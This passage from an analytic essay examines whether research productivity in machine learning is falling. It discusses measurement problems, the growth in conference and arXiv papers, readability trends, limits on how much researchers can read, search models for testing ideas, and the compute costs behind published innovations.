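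Measuring research effort by spending avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Competition for the same few people can push up their pay, so a laboratory's budget may grow faster than its staff. If spending quadruples while pay doubles, the laboratory can employ only twice as many people, and an analyst who used the raw budget would greatly underestimate the returns to research. Dividing spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, corrects for this but not for a fall in average ability like the one Ekerdt and Wu found, so the corrected figure may still overstate the growth in effort.

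Measuring research input by the number of researchers or their pay leaves out the equipment they use. Douglas and Verstyuk find that patents and publications doubled about every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two, so a count of authors misses the fastest-growing input. Some gains in benchmark scores also come from training larger models rather than from better ideas. Both errors make researchers look more productive than they are, so correcting them would steepen the fall in productivity that Besiroglu finds.

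### Two rising lines

Research effort and progress in machine learning have both risen for years. The ratio of their growth rates measures the returns to research only if researchers caused the progress, because such a ratio can be calculated for any two steadily growing quantities, even if neither causes the other.

Erdil and colleagues estimated an $r$ of about 0.25 for the American economy, close to Bloom and colleagues' 0.32, but they had to assume that adding researchers speeds up progress, which the data could not confirm. In 6 of 100 resampled versions of the data, the best fit had a negative $\lambda$, which would mean that extra researchers slowed progress. This is hard to believe, and it is more likely that research effort was measured poorly.

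Stockfish offers better evidence because the number of tests rose and fell in ways that did not simply follow the program's efficiency. Erdil and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 80 percent of the record, used it to predict the rest, and compared it with an alternative in which the amount of testing made no difference. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the formula as under the alternative, which the researchers consider only a slight advantage.

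The comparison does not show whether testing drives progress, since progress may also encourage testing. Researchers usually address this problem by finding a factor that affects progress only by changing the amount of research, perhaps an unexpected funding cut made for unrelated reasons. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor for their data but did not find one.

### Percentages or absolute gains

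Critics have long objected to how Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment, argues that there is no reason to treat steady percentage growth as the natural benchmark. An essay published by the OECD illustrates the disagreement with crop yields. If a constant research effort adds 1.5 units to the yield every year, growth is 1.5 percent when the yield is 100 units but only 1 percent when it reaches 150. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling research productivity, while their critics would say that each researcher is achieving as much as before.

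Clancy accepts the arithmetic but replies that it misses what Bloom and colleagues were testing. The growth models they tested assume that a fixed amount of research resources produces a fixed absolute number of new ideas. But resources include tools as well as people, and tools improve as the economy grows. A researcher today has faster computers and more knowledge to draw on than one in 1970. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, these improvements should be just enough for the same number of people to sustain steady percentage growth, but the evidence shows that they are not. Clancy also gives a simpler reply: people have come to expect steady percentage growth, so it is useful to know that sustaining it takes more and more effort.

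This reply is persuasive for machine learning, where compute has become much cheaper. If it takes more researchers to make progress at the same percentage rate, even with much better tools, something else must be getting harder.

In software, the distinction between absolute and percentage gains can also depend on the units. Chess programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. Erdil and colleagues treat a gain of 99 Elo points as equivalent to a doubling of efficiency, so a team that adds 99 points every year makes constant absolute progress in rating and exponential progress in efficiency. Anyone who pays for compute has a good reason to prefer the efficiency scale, because doubling efficiency halves the training bill, whatever its size.

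The choice of measure may also explain an apparent contradiction in the evidence. In *Are ideas being fished out?*, Klüppel and Knott (2022) estimate that American firms produce more new knowledge as the existing stock of knowledge grows, and conclude that "fishing out" does not explain falling research productivity. As with Stockfish, however, absolute gains can grow with the stock while percentage gains shrink, so firms could be producing more new knowledge than ever without sustaining a steady percentage rate of growth.

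### Ideas or markets

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, makes the different objection that Bloom and colleagues measured the wrong thing. They infer research productivity from the growth of an output such as crop yields. But if breeders kept producing better seeds and farmers did not buy them, because they had not heard of the seeds or did not want the risk, yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive even though they were as productive as ever.

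The article relies mainly on an early version of the research in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). The researchers linked census records of American firms to the firms' patents, and used patents as a direct count of ideas. In that early version, the average firm's patents per dollar of research had risen by 50 percent since 1977. The figures vary too much between firms for us to be sure of a rise, but they show no sign of the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues would predict.

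Because an increase in patents could reflect more trivial patents, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The patents for the telephone and the elevator score highly on this measure. Breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled, while the average patent's stock market value had fallen, so firms seemed to be inventing better things but earning less from them.

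According to the article, how well markets reward good firms explains the decline. An economy's productivity depends on how productive each firm is and on how much of the market the best firms win. Other economists have found that the average American firm's productivity kept growing at its earlier rate, while less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. In a separate analysis, almost all of the decline came from lagging firms that no longer caught up with the leaders. The article does not identify the cause, but market power, regulation and poor judgment by investors are all candidates.

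The weakest point in this argument is the use of patents to count ideas. Firms file patents for many reasons, and changes in the law can alter how many they file without changing how much they discover. A rising count also fits Jones's thin-tailed model, in which steady growth needs ever more ideas. On that reading, the falling market value of the average patent would be a sign of diminishing returns. As evidence against this reading, Fort and colleagues report in the 2026 version that the relationship between the growth of a firm's patents and the growth of its productivity stayed fairly steady over about four decades, while the productivity growth that patents do not explain declined.

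The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count a fixed percentage improvement, and Fort and colleagues count an invention that someone thought worth protecting, so inventions per dollar could hold steady while improvements per researcher fall. The market explanation also works better for whole economies than for single technologies. Chips became denser at the same rate for decades and manufacturers sold them in huge numbers, so weak demand cannot explain why the work came to need 18 times as many researchers.

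Machine learning benchmarks are less exposed to market problems, since a published score counts whether or not anyone buys the product. But benchmark scores reflect only the ideas that someone noticed, tested and built into a leading system. If researchers kept producing good proposals but fewer of them reached leading systems, measured productivity would fall just as it would if good proposals had become rare.

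There is some indirect evidence that the burden of knowledge, the amount a newcomer must learn before being able to contribute, is rising in AI. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a post on an online forum, concludes that it probably is, based on indicators such as the size of research teams and the number of references per paper. This evidence is suggestive at best, because larger teams and longer reference lists can have other causes, such as more expensive experiments or changing customs about whom to credit. The post also notes that total progress need not slow if the field keeps adding resources.

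## How much of the literature a researcher can read

An idea can improve a leading model only if someone who builds models hears about it. In machine learning, people usually announce ideas in papers, and the most prestigious papers appear at a few large annual conferences. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) report in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* that NeurIPS, one of the best known of these conferences, accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987, its first year, and about 4,500 in 2024. Reading the 2024 papers at half an hour each would take 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

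### The number of papers

The table shows how NeurIPS has grown. The figures up to 2024 come from Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an unofficial tally, and the 2025 figures come from the organisers' *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The tally for 2024 is lower than Rangarajan and Krishnan's 4,500, probably because the two counts include different parts of the conference. The reading times are based on half an hour per paper.

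| Year | Papers submitted | Papers accepted | Hours to read the accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | no figure | 90 | 45 |
| 2005 | 822 | 207 | 104 |
| 2015 | 1,838 | 403 | 202 |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 1,899 | 950 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 | 2,018 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 2,645 |

In 2005 a researcher could have read everything NeurIPS accepted in under three weeks. The 2025 conference accepted 26 times as many papers, and between 2015 and 2025 the number doubled about every 2.7 years. NeurIPS has accepted between 20 and 30 percent of submissions in nearly every year on record, including 24.5 percent in 2025, so the growth came mostly from more submissions rather than a higher acceptance rate. A steady acceptance rate does not limit the number of papers there are to read. To hold the 2025 conference to 250 papers, NeurIPS would have had to accept about 1.2 percent of submissions.

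ICML accepted 6,352 papers in 2026, according to the Chinese news report *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026). The organisers chose 536 of them as spotlights, a special mention. These made up 2.2 percent of submissions, so there were about 24,000 submissions in total. Reading only the spotlights would take 268 hours at half an hour each. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, received 16,092 submissions in 2026, 24 percent more than the year before, and accepted 4,089, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

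The most recent round of these three conferences therefore produced 15,731 papers. Someone who reads five papers a week for 50 weeks, at half an hour each, gets through 250 a year, or 1.6 percent of that total, in 125 hours. Reading all 15,731 abstracts at one minute each would take 262 hours.

Researchers post many papers on arXiv, a free site that checks submissions only lightly, either long before a conference or instead of one. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *AI 灌水稿激增* that the number of papers arXiv received across all subjects rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Over the same two years, submissions to its artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold.

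Part of this growth is not new research. The site's staff blame AI writing tools, which make it easy to split one study into several papers or to produce a paper with little in it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's editorial advisory council, said that a small number of authors were sending in many poor manuscripts, which delayed the checking of good ones by days or weeks. Since 1 October 2026, the site has limited each person to two submissions a month. A reader loses little by skipping a bad paper, so the raw count overstates how much useful work goes unread. But the reader still has to work out which papers are bad, and a fluent abstract makes that slower.

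### How hard the papers are to read

Half an hour per paper is itself only an assumption, and it may be getting less realistic. Rangarajan and Krishnan ran standard readability formulas on the abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers, and on millions of other abstracts for comparison. Their main measure is Flesch Reading Ease:

$$\text{score} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

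A higher score means easier text, and they describe a score near 10 as needing doctoral-level reading skill. The average score for NeurIPS abstracts fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024, though one of their chart captions gives 25 and 10. All 15 formulas they tried showed the text getting harder to read.

Small changes can lower a score by 11 points, such as making sentences 11 words longer on average or adding 13 syllables to every 100 words. The formula also does not account for what readers already know. It treats "regularization" as difficult because it has six syllables, though every machine learning researcher knows the word, and "loss" as easy because it has one, though an outsider would not know its technical meaning. A falling score is therefore reasonable evidence that abstracts have become harder for newcomers and people from other fields, but much weaker evidence that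 specialists struggle with them.

Scientific writing in general has become harder to read by these measures, but scores fell faster for machine learning papers than for other papers on arXiv. Rangarajan and Krishnan conclude that the growth of the field cannot explain the difference, since other subjects grew at comparable rates. Their conclusion looks doubtful, at least for recent years, when submissions on artificial intelligence grew sixfold while total submissions to arXiv doubled. Rapid growth could plausibly make writing worse by bringing in many inexperienced, hurried authors.

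Acronyms are another obstacle, because a reader has to memorise each new one. NeurIPS titles had 0.33 acronyms per 100 words in 1987 and 3.21 in 2024. Medical abstracts use acronyms even more heavily than NeurIPS abstracts, but many of theirs are common vocabulary, such as RCT for randomised controlled trial. About 89 percent of the distinct acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts appear fewer than ten times, against 79 percent across science as a whole. The gap is smaller in a closer comparison within arXiv, where the share is 88 percent for machine learning and about 83 percent for everything else. The count misses many invented names, because a word qualifies only if it has at least as many capitals as small letters and digits combined. AdamW, for example, has two capitals and three small letters, so it is not counted.

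Rangarajan and Krishnan also asked six language models to rate every NeurIPS abstract for ease of reading on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings stayed roughly flat until 2022 and then rose, whereas the formulas showed a decline. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that language models give higher ratings to the smooth style of AI-assisted writing, which became common after 2022. Frequent exposure to technical terms may also make them easy for the models, as it does for specialists. The study had no human raters, so it is uncertain whether researchers need more time per paper than in 1987.

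Some evidence suggests that papers that are hard to read get fewer readers. Among NeurIPS papers from the same year, the abstracts of the most-cited 10% scored 2.1 points higher on the Flesch reading ease scale than those of the least-cited 10%, and their sentences were 1.2 words shorter. These differences are small, and they may arise because strong research groups both do better work and write better abstracts.

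The style of abstracts makes it harder to choose what to read. Promotional words, such as those claiming novelty or importance, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words in NeurIPS abstracts between 2015 and 2024. If every abstract claims a major advance, a reader with only a minute to spare learns little from the claim. Rangarajan and Krishnan propose limits on new acronyms, a plain-language summary, and a rule that authors name the three earlier works their paper depends on most. NeurIPS (2026) said in its October newsletter that it now asks authors whose papers are accepted for a plain summary of up to 150 words. The summaries are meant for journalists, policymakers and possible collaborators, but researchers in neighbouring specialities could use them too.

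### Pairs of papers

Limits on reading may matter most for ideas that combine earlier ones. Weitzman and Jones saw such combinations as abundant, but someone still has to think of each one, and this is easiest for a person who knows both parts.

Suppose a field has $S$ researchers and $N$ papers, and each researcher reads $R$ of the papers, chosen at random. The chance that a particular researcher has read a particular paper is $R/N$. The chance that they have read both papers in a particular pair is about $(R/N)^2$. Adding this up over all the researchers gives an upper limit on the share of pairs that at least one person has read:

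$$\text{share of pairs} \le S\left(\frac{R}{N}\right)^2$$

If 50,000 researchers each read 250 of 100,000 papers, at least one researcher will have read both papers in at most 31 percent of all possible pairs. If the numbers of researchers and papers both double and everyone still reads 250, the limit drops to 16 percent. Several people may have read the same pair, and allowing for that lowers the figures to about 27 and 14 percent if researchers choose papers at random.

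A researcher who reads 250 papers covers about 31,000 pairs of papers, so 100,000 researchers can cover twice as many pairs as 50,000 can. But doubling the number of papers quadruples the number of pairs, from 5 billion to 20 billion. To keep the limit on the share of pairs covered at 31 percent, each researcher would have to read about 354 papers instead of 250, and 500 after the next doubling. The limit for combinations of three papers is much lower, at 0.08 percent before the field doubles and 0.02 percent after.

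In this example, the average paper has 125 readers both before and after the doubling, because the number of researchers grows as fast as the number of papers. If each researcher writes more, so that there are 200,000 papers for 50,000 researchers, the average paper has about 63 readers and the limit on pairs falls to 8 percent. Over the twentieth century, the numbers of scientific papers and authors grew at nearly the same rate, with about two papers per author, though the ratio has risen in recent decades. If AI writing tools raise the ratio quickly, as the figures from arXiv suggest, the number of papers will grow faster than the number of readers.

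Researchers read famous papers much more than others. If half of each person's 250 papers come from the same few hundred well-known ones, only 125 come from the rest of the literature. At most 8 percent of the pairs among those lesser-known papers then have a common reader. Knowing the same famous papers helps researchers understand one another, but pairs of lesser-known papers, which have the best chance of yielding something unexpected, get the least attention.

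Researchers also read mostly within their own speciality, and this changes the result more. Suppose the same field is divided into 50 specialities, each with 1,000 researchers and 2,000 papers, and everyone reads only within their own. Each researcher then reads an eighth of the papers in their speciality. On average, about 16 people have read both papers in any pair within a speciality, so almost every such pair has at least one reader. But those pairs make up only 2 percent of all the pairs in the field, and nobody has read both papers in any of the others.

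Reading a little outside the speciality solves much of this problem. If everyone reads 200 papers in their own speciality and 50 chosen at random from outside it, the average pair of papers within a speciality still has about ten readers, and up to 11 percent of the pairs that cross specialities have one. These numbers depend entirely on the assumptions, but they suggest that a researcher who reads only about their own topic mostly repeats reading that colleagues have already done.

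The calculation leaves out factors that would push its result in both directions. A researcher who reads two papers may not notice that they belong together, and few people remember the details of a paper from three years ago. But a researcher can also learn enough about an idea from a talk or a footnote without reading the paper. Above all, most pairs are worthless, so a field could miss 90 percent of them and lose very little if its members had a good sense of where to look.

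### The burden of knowledge

As the literature grows, newcomers also have to learn more before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones set out this "burden of knowledge" argument in 2009. Researchers can respond by training for longer, specialising more narrowly or working in larger teams. If the burden is rising, researchers should be older when they make their first contribution, and papers should have more authors and longer reference lists.

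Teams help because their members can divide the reading. Suppose the 50,000 researchers in the earlier example work in teams of five, and the members of each team read different papers and tell one another everything useful. Each of the 10,000 teams then knows 1,250 papers, and about 79 percent of pairs of papers are familiar to at least one team, compared with 27 percent for people working alone. When the field doubles, though, teams have to double in size to maintain that percentage. A team of five has ten pairs of people who need to talk and a team of ten has 45, so more and more of the effort goes into telling colleagues things.

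The forum post that looked for a rising burden in AI used team size and the number of references per paper as evidence. Its author searched a public database for AI-related papers from 1980 to 2023 and kept two groups: 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, and 1,422 prominent papers from arXiv. The author kept to the same 12 publications so that differences in house style would not produce a false trend. Both averages rose in each group, and they rose faster on arXiv.

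The database had large gaps. It held only 48 early papers from NeurIPS, which accepted more than 1,700 before 2000. The author argued that such gaps would not bias the result but did not test this. He also lacked the authors' ages and did not separate people's first papers from the rest, which earlier studies of mathematics and economics had done. Senior researchers may collaborate and cite more, in which case an ageing profession would show the same trend. One commenter pointed out that students now face pressure to publish more papers and can easily do so by adding their names to colleagues' papers. The author later accepted that he had put the conclusion too strongly.

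Rangarajan and Krishnan's far more complete figures for NeurIPS show the same rise. The number of authors per paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. The average reference list grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to about 61 in 2022, then shrank to 56 in 2023 and 55 in 2024. Researchers probably didn't need to know less in 2024 than in 2022, so the length of the list must depend at least partly on custom. Even at its peak, the list had grown less than sixfold while the conference had grown about 30-fold, so each author may know a smaller share of the field despite citing more papers.

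The burden may also be lighter in machine learning than in older sciences. Much of what a newcomer would have learned fifteen years ago is no longer needed to work on language models, and free software such as PyTorch performs many steps that researchers once had to understand and program themselves. Someone improving an optimizer needs to know how training works and what the best current optimizers do, but can ignore most of the thousands of papers on computer vision. But a large training run now involves specialists in chips, data and numerical methods, and nobody is expert in all three. The burden may therefore be heavier for people who have to make several ideas work together in one model than for people who propose ideas.

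### What happens to unread papers

When there is too much to read, people often choose what others have already chosen. For each year in ten scientific fields of different sizes, Chu and Evans (2021) calculated the chance that a new paper would ever be among the 0.1 percent most cited in its field, even for a single year. If the top papers changed often, this chance would be above 0.1 percent, because many papers would reach the top at some point. It was above 0.1 percent in small fields but below it in the largest, so papers that had reached the top of the largest fields tended to stay there.

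They found the same pattern in the 50 most cited papers of each year: the larger the field, the more of those papers were still in the top 50 a year later. One explanation is that readers in a small field can consider each new paper carefully, while those in a large field rely on works that everyone knows. Authors then cite these works because reviewers expect them to, which makes the works even better known.

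The finding has other possible explanations. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and a new one might take decades to catch up even if it were just as good. Chu and Evans reduced this problem by looking only at papers from 2000 or earlier, with citations up to 2014, so every paper had over a decade to be cited. Authors may also cite a few standard works out of habit, to show where their own work fits, while getting their ideas from newer papers. And if ideas are getting harder to find, later papers may deserve fewer citations. The study cannot distinguish a failure to notice good papers from a shortage of them, and measurements of research productivity have the same problem.

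Studies that do not rely on citations have similar findings. Milojević (2015) extracted topics from the titles of scientific papers and counted how many different ones occurred in a random sample of 10,000. The number rose for most of the twentieth century, but its growth slowed from the 1970s and it has recently begun to fall slightly. Carayol, Lahatte and Llopis (2019) found that from 1999 to 2013 the number of papers grew faster than the number of different keywords that authors used to describe them. A crowded field with a narrow range of topics also has more duplication.

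As the number of papers has grown, researchers across science as a whole have cited proportionally more old work. Larivière, Archambault and Gingras (2007) found that the share of citations going to papers from the previous five years had fallen sharply since the 1950s. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) found that the share going to the previous ten years kept falling until 2014 in almost every field. These shares fell mainly because authors added many references to older work, while citing recent work about as often as before. Cui and colleagues suggest that this happened because the workforce is ageing and older scientists know older papers, but it would also happen if the older discoveries were bigger.

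Machine learning has a younger literature than most sciences. In a literature that grows by 5 percent a year, about a fifth of the papers are less than five years old. At NeurIPS, papers from 2021 to 2025 make up about 60 percent of all the papers the conference has accepted. Someone who picked NeurIPS papers at random would mostly pick recent ones, so a high share of recent references in machine learning is weak evidence that researchers neglect older work. A fair test would compare the ages of the papers researchers cite with the ages of the papers they could have cited.

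Old papers are at a particular disadvantage in this field. Authors usually compare a new method with the best recent ones, and a paper looks obsolete once a later model beats its results, even if its central idea was sound. A search for the modern name of an idea may also miss an old paper that used a different term. Muon's developers seem at first to have missed the earlier work on orthogonalizing updates.

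Independent rediscovery limits the harm done when a paper goes unread. The field still got the idea, but it lost the earlier paper's head start. That loss is hard to measure, because the earlier method was slower and might not have caught on even with more readers. An idea is permanently lost only if nobody reads about it and nobody thinks of it again. Ideas that follow naturally from current practice are the least likely to be lost, since many people work close to them. An unusual idea from someone outside the main research groups is at greater risk, because there may be nobody else in a position to think of it.

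### How a field can use more than anyone reads

An idea needs to reach only the few people who can do something with it. Most researchers never read the papers behind most of the ideas they use. For example, a researcher can select Muon from PyTorch's built-in optimizers without reading a paper about it.

Searching also makes a large difference. Suppose only 20 people could use a certain idea, and each reads 250 of the field's 100,000 papers at random. The chance that at least one of them reads the right paper is about 5 percent. If each first narrows the field to the 2,000 papers on their topic and reads 250 of those, the chance rises to about 93 percent. But this only works if the search returns the right paper. An optimizer idea that first appears in a paper about an unrelated problem is left among the other 98,000, where the 20 people would find it only by luck.

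Surveys and careful comparisons reduce how much a researcher has to read. Wen and colleagues tested ten newer optimizers against a tuned AdamW, and reading their paper teaches more about which ones work than reading the ten original papers, in a tenth of the time. Such work becomes more useful as the literature grows, since each hour spent on it saves time for more people. But researchers have less incentive to do it, because a new method usually brings more credit than a fair test of ten old ones. A survey also passes on its authors' blind spots, and whatever they leave out becomes even harder to find. Language models can speed up the search, but when Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) compared a model's choice of papers with their own in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, they found only 20 percent overlap.

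Conferences also filter papers, and they have been able to expand reviewing because the people who submit papers can also review them. The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 21,921 technical reviewers for 21,575 submissions. If each paper had four reviews, the average reviewer read about four papers, a manageable number. But the 1,985 area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions, had about 11 papers each, and the 240 senior area chairs above them had about 90 each. The organisers wrote that decisions mostly followed the reviewers' scores and that they checked many of the exceptions themselves, but did not have time to check them all.

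Reviewers can thus keep judging individual papers however large the field becomes, at least if the papers are honest work. But they cannot reduce the literature to what one person can read unless they accept far fewer papers. That would mean rejecting more good papers, probably unusual ones especially, because reviewers disagree about them. As a compromise, conferences can rank the papers they accept. Paper Copilot lists 77 papers that NeurIPS chose for talks in 2025 and 683 spotlights, which would together take 380 hours to read. These are only the top seventh of the conference's accepted papers, but a person who reads 250 papers a year would need three years to read them.

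Specialisation, search and shared software probably prevent the worst losses from limited reading, and an idea with a large and obvious benefit is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. Muon spread partly because a public contest measured its gain with a single number that anyone could check. Researchers are most likely to miss ideas that combine distant specialities or whose advantage is not yet obvious. A paper from a small group that reports a 10 percent gain on a small model looks like hundreds of others, and reading it more carefully would not reveal whether the gain holds for a larger model.

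## What it costs to test an idea

A gain on a small model may or may not carry over to a large one, and finding out means paying for a test. The bill depends mainly on how many FLOPs the test needs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOPs into dollars like this:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

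NVIDIA's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOPs per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed a real program reaches. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for most training and a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, the smallest run in Moonshot's scaling-law experiments would cost about $45 and the largest about $900. A run the size of Moonlight would cost about $180,000, and one the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro about $22 million.

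### When another test is worth the price

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out when a searcher should stop paying for more tests. In his model, Pandora faces a number of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside. She pays to open a box, and when she stops she keeps only the best reward she has found. She should open another box only while the improvement she can expect on her best reward exceeds the cost of opening it. If there is no delay, the point of indifference $z$ satisfies

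$$c = \int_z^{\infty} (x - z)\, f(x)\, dx$$

where $c$ is the cost and $f(x)$ describes how likely each reward $x$ is. The right side is the average improvement on $z$, with every reward below $z$ counting as no improvement. Weitzman calls $z$ the reservation price. When the boxes differ, Pandora opens the one with the highest reservation price first, and stops when her best reward is higher than the reservation price of every box still closed.

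With the exponential distribution used earlier, the expected improvement on $z$ equals the chance of beating it, $e^{-z}$, so the searcher stops once the best idea so far is worth more than $\ln(1/c)$. The table compares this case with the earlier Pareto distribution, using illustrative figures.

| Payoffs | Cost of one test | Average number of tests | Average total spent on tests | Average net gain |
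|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Exponential | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Exponential | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Pareto | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Pareto | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

Cheaper tests make more ideas worth trying under both distributions. With the exponential distribution, each tenfold fall in the cost of a test adds 2.3 to the net gain and leaves total spending on tests unchanged. With the Pareto distribution, a tenfold fall justifies spending ten times as much in total, because one of the next few thousand ideas may be extremely valuable.

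The table assumes an unlimited supply of ideas. A laboratory with only 50 ideas from the exponential distribution would gain 4.0 on average if it tested them all at a cost of 0.01 each. Free tests would raise that only to 4.5. Past a certain point, a laboratory with few ideas gains little from reducing the cost of testing.

Weitzman's rule also affects the order in which to test ideas. In his example, a research department needs one new production process and has two candidates. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one in five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10 percent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first, which gives an expected 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. It can then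 skip alpha if omega succeeds and develop alpha if omega fails. The difference is small here, but in general it can be worth testing a risky idea early, even if its average payoff is poor, when a safer one is available as a fallback.

Weitzman warned that his simple rule depends heavily on his assumptions. In his model, Pandora opens one box at a time, learns nothing about the other boxes from it, and cannot abandon a box halfway. Machine learning researchers run tests in parallel, learn from related ideas and stop runs that look weak. Stopping early is risky, however, because rankings can flip late in training, as Wen and colleagues found. More importantly, a training run gives only a noisy estimate of what an idea is worth, whereas Pandora sees exactly what is in the box.

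### Many small tests or a few large ones

A researcher with a fixed budget and noisy tests can try many ideas roughly or a few precisely. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) analyses this choice for A/B tests, in which a company shows a new version of a web page to some users and the old version to others. It finds that the company should run many small tests if most of the gains come from rare, very large successes, and a few large ones if the distribution of gains has a thinner tail.

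The dividing line is a tail exponent of 3, and an earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), gives a rough argument for it. The noise in a result shrinks with the square root of the number of users, $n$. A small test can therefore reliably pick out only ideas whose effect exceeds some multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adding up the value of all the ideas above that level, for a tail with exponent $a$, gives

$$\text{value of a small test} \propto n^{(a-1)/2}$$

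If $a$ is 2, doubling the size of a test multiplies its value by only 1.41, so splitting the users between two ideas yields 1.41 times as much value as testing one idea on all of them. If $a$ is 4, doubling the size multiplies the value by 2.83, and splitting the users loses about 30 percent of the value. The formula holds only for small tests. Once a test is very large, extra users help only with close calls, where a wrong decision loses little value.

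The draft applies this to about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. The experiments averaged about 19 million users each. Most changes had almost no effect, and a handful had large ones. For the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, the estimated tail exponent was 1.15, far below 3. Running 20 percent more tests, each correspondingly smaller, would have raised expected profits by about 18.5 percent. But for two long-term measures of whether users keep coming back, the exponents were about 4, which favours large tests. So the right test size can depend on the measure of success, even for the same product and engineers.

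*A/B Testing* warns against applying the results for Bing to other settings, but other work on online tests has reached similar conclusions. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) considers a fixed pool of 250 million users, a large stock of untested ideas and no cost for starting another test. Under these conditions, the best plan is to run several orders of magnitude more tests than companies do now, each with far fewer than the usual several million users.

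In machine learning, compute takes the place of users, and if gains have a heavy tail, the same reasoning favours many small runs. A small A/B test is imprecise, but more users or repeats will correct that. Repeating a run on a small model also makes the result more precise, but the idea may behave differently in a large model, and the repeats would not reveal this.

### What successful ideas took to develop

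The best public data on how much compute such tests use comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The paper lists 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Barnett chose innovations that developers had used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors, whether or not the papers behind them were famous.

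For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOPs for every model trained, including those for ablations. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used. The next table gives some of his FLOP estimates. I converted them to times and costs on H100s, assuming 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, so the costs are not what the original teams paid.

| Innovation | Year | FLOPs | Time on eight H100s | Cost |
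|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 1 hour | $20 |
| Transformer, the design behind most language models | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 hours | $90 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central step in Transformers | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 4 days | $1,400 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, on balancing model size and text | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ | 20 months | $240,000 |
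| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ | 6 years | $870,000 |

Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, FLOPs grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Barnett estimates that compute per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation nearly doubled each year.

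Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of FLOPs. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so the result is identical and can be checked without training a whole model. Testing them can still take a lot of hardware for a short time. Tests of one 2021 method for spreading training over many chips used machines about as fast as 485 H100s, which would have excluded most university groups.

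Barnett wanted to find out whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping compute. He concluded that caps alone probably would not slow it much, since limiting researchers to either the FLOPs used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. His list gives reason to doubt that this still holds, because a cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs would have allowed 21 of the 36 innovations but none of the eight from 2024. Only 23 entries have a figure for hardware, and none of those is from 2024, so the result for eight H100s applies only to earlier years. Barnett expects the median innovation to need about 10²⁴ FLOPs and 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trends continue, and thinks caps at that level might slow progress.

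These figures are lower than what the innovations cost the field because they leave out failed and unpublished experiments. If one idea in ten works and a failure costs as much as a success, each useful idea costs ten times what its paper reports. The gap would also widen over time if ideas are getting harder to find, since each success would take more failed attempts. The figures also leave out later tests at scale by other teams. A count based on Jordan's original Muon experiments, for example, would miss everything Moonshot spent to make Muon work in Moonlight.

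Barnett points out that researchers used at least as much compute as the figures show, but may have needed less. Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, and some of the runs in a paper may be there only to satisfy reviewers. Under a strict cap on compute, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop bad ones sooner and choose different ideas.

### The falling price of the same test

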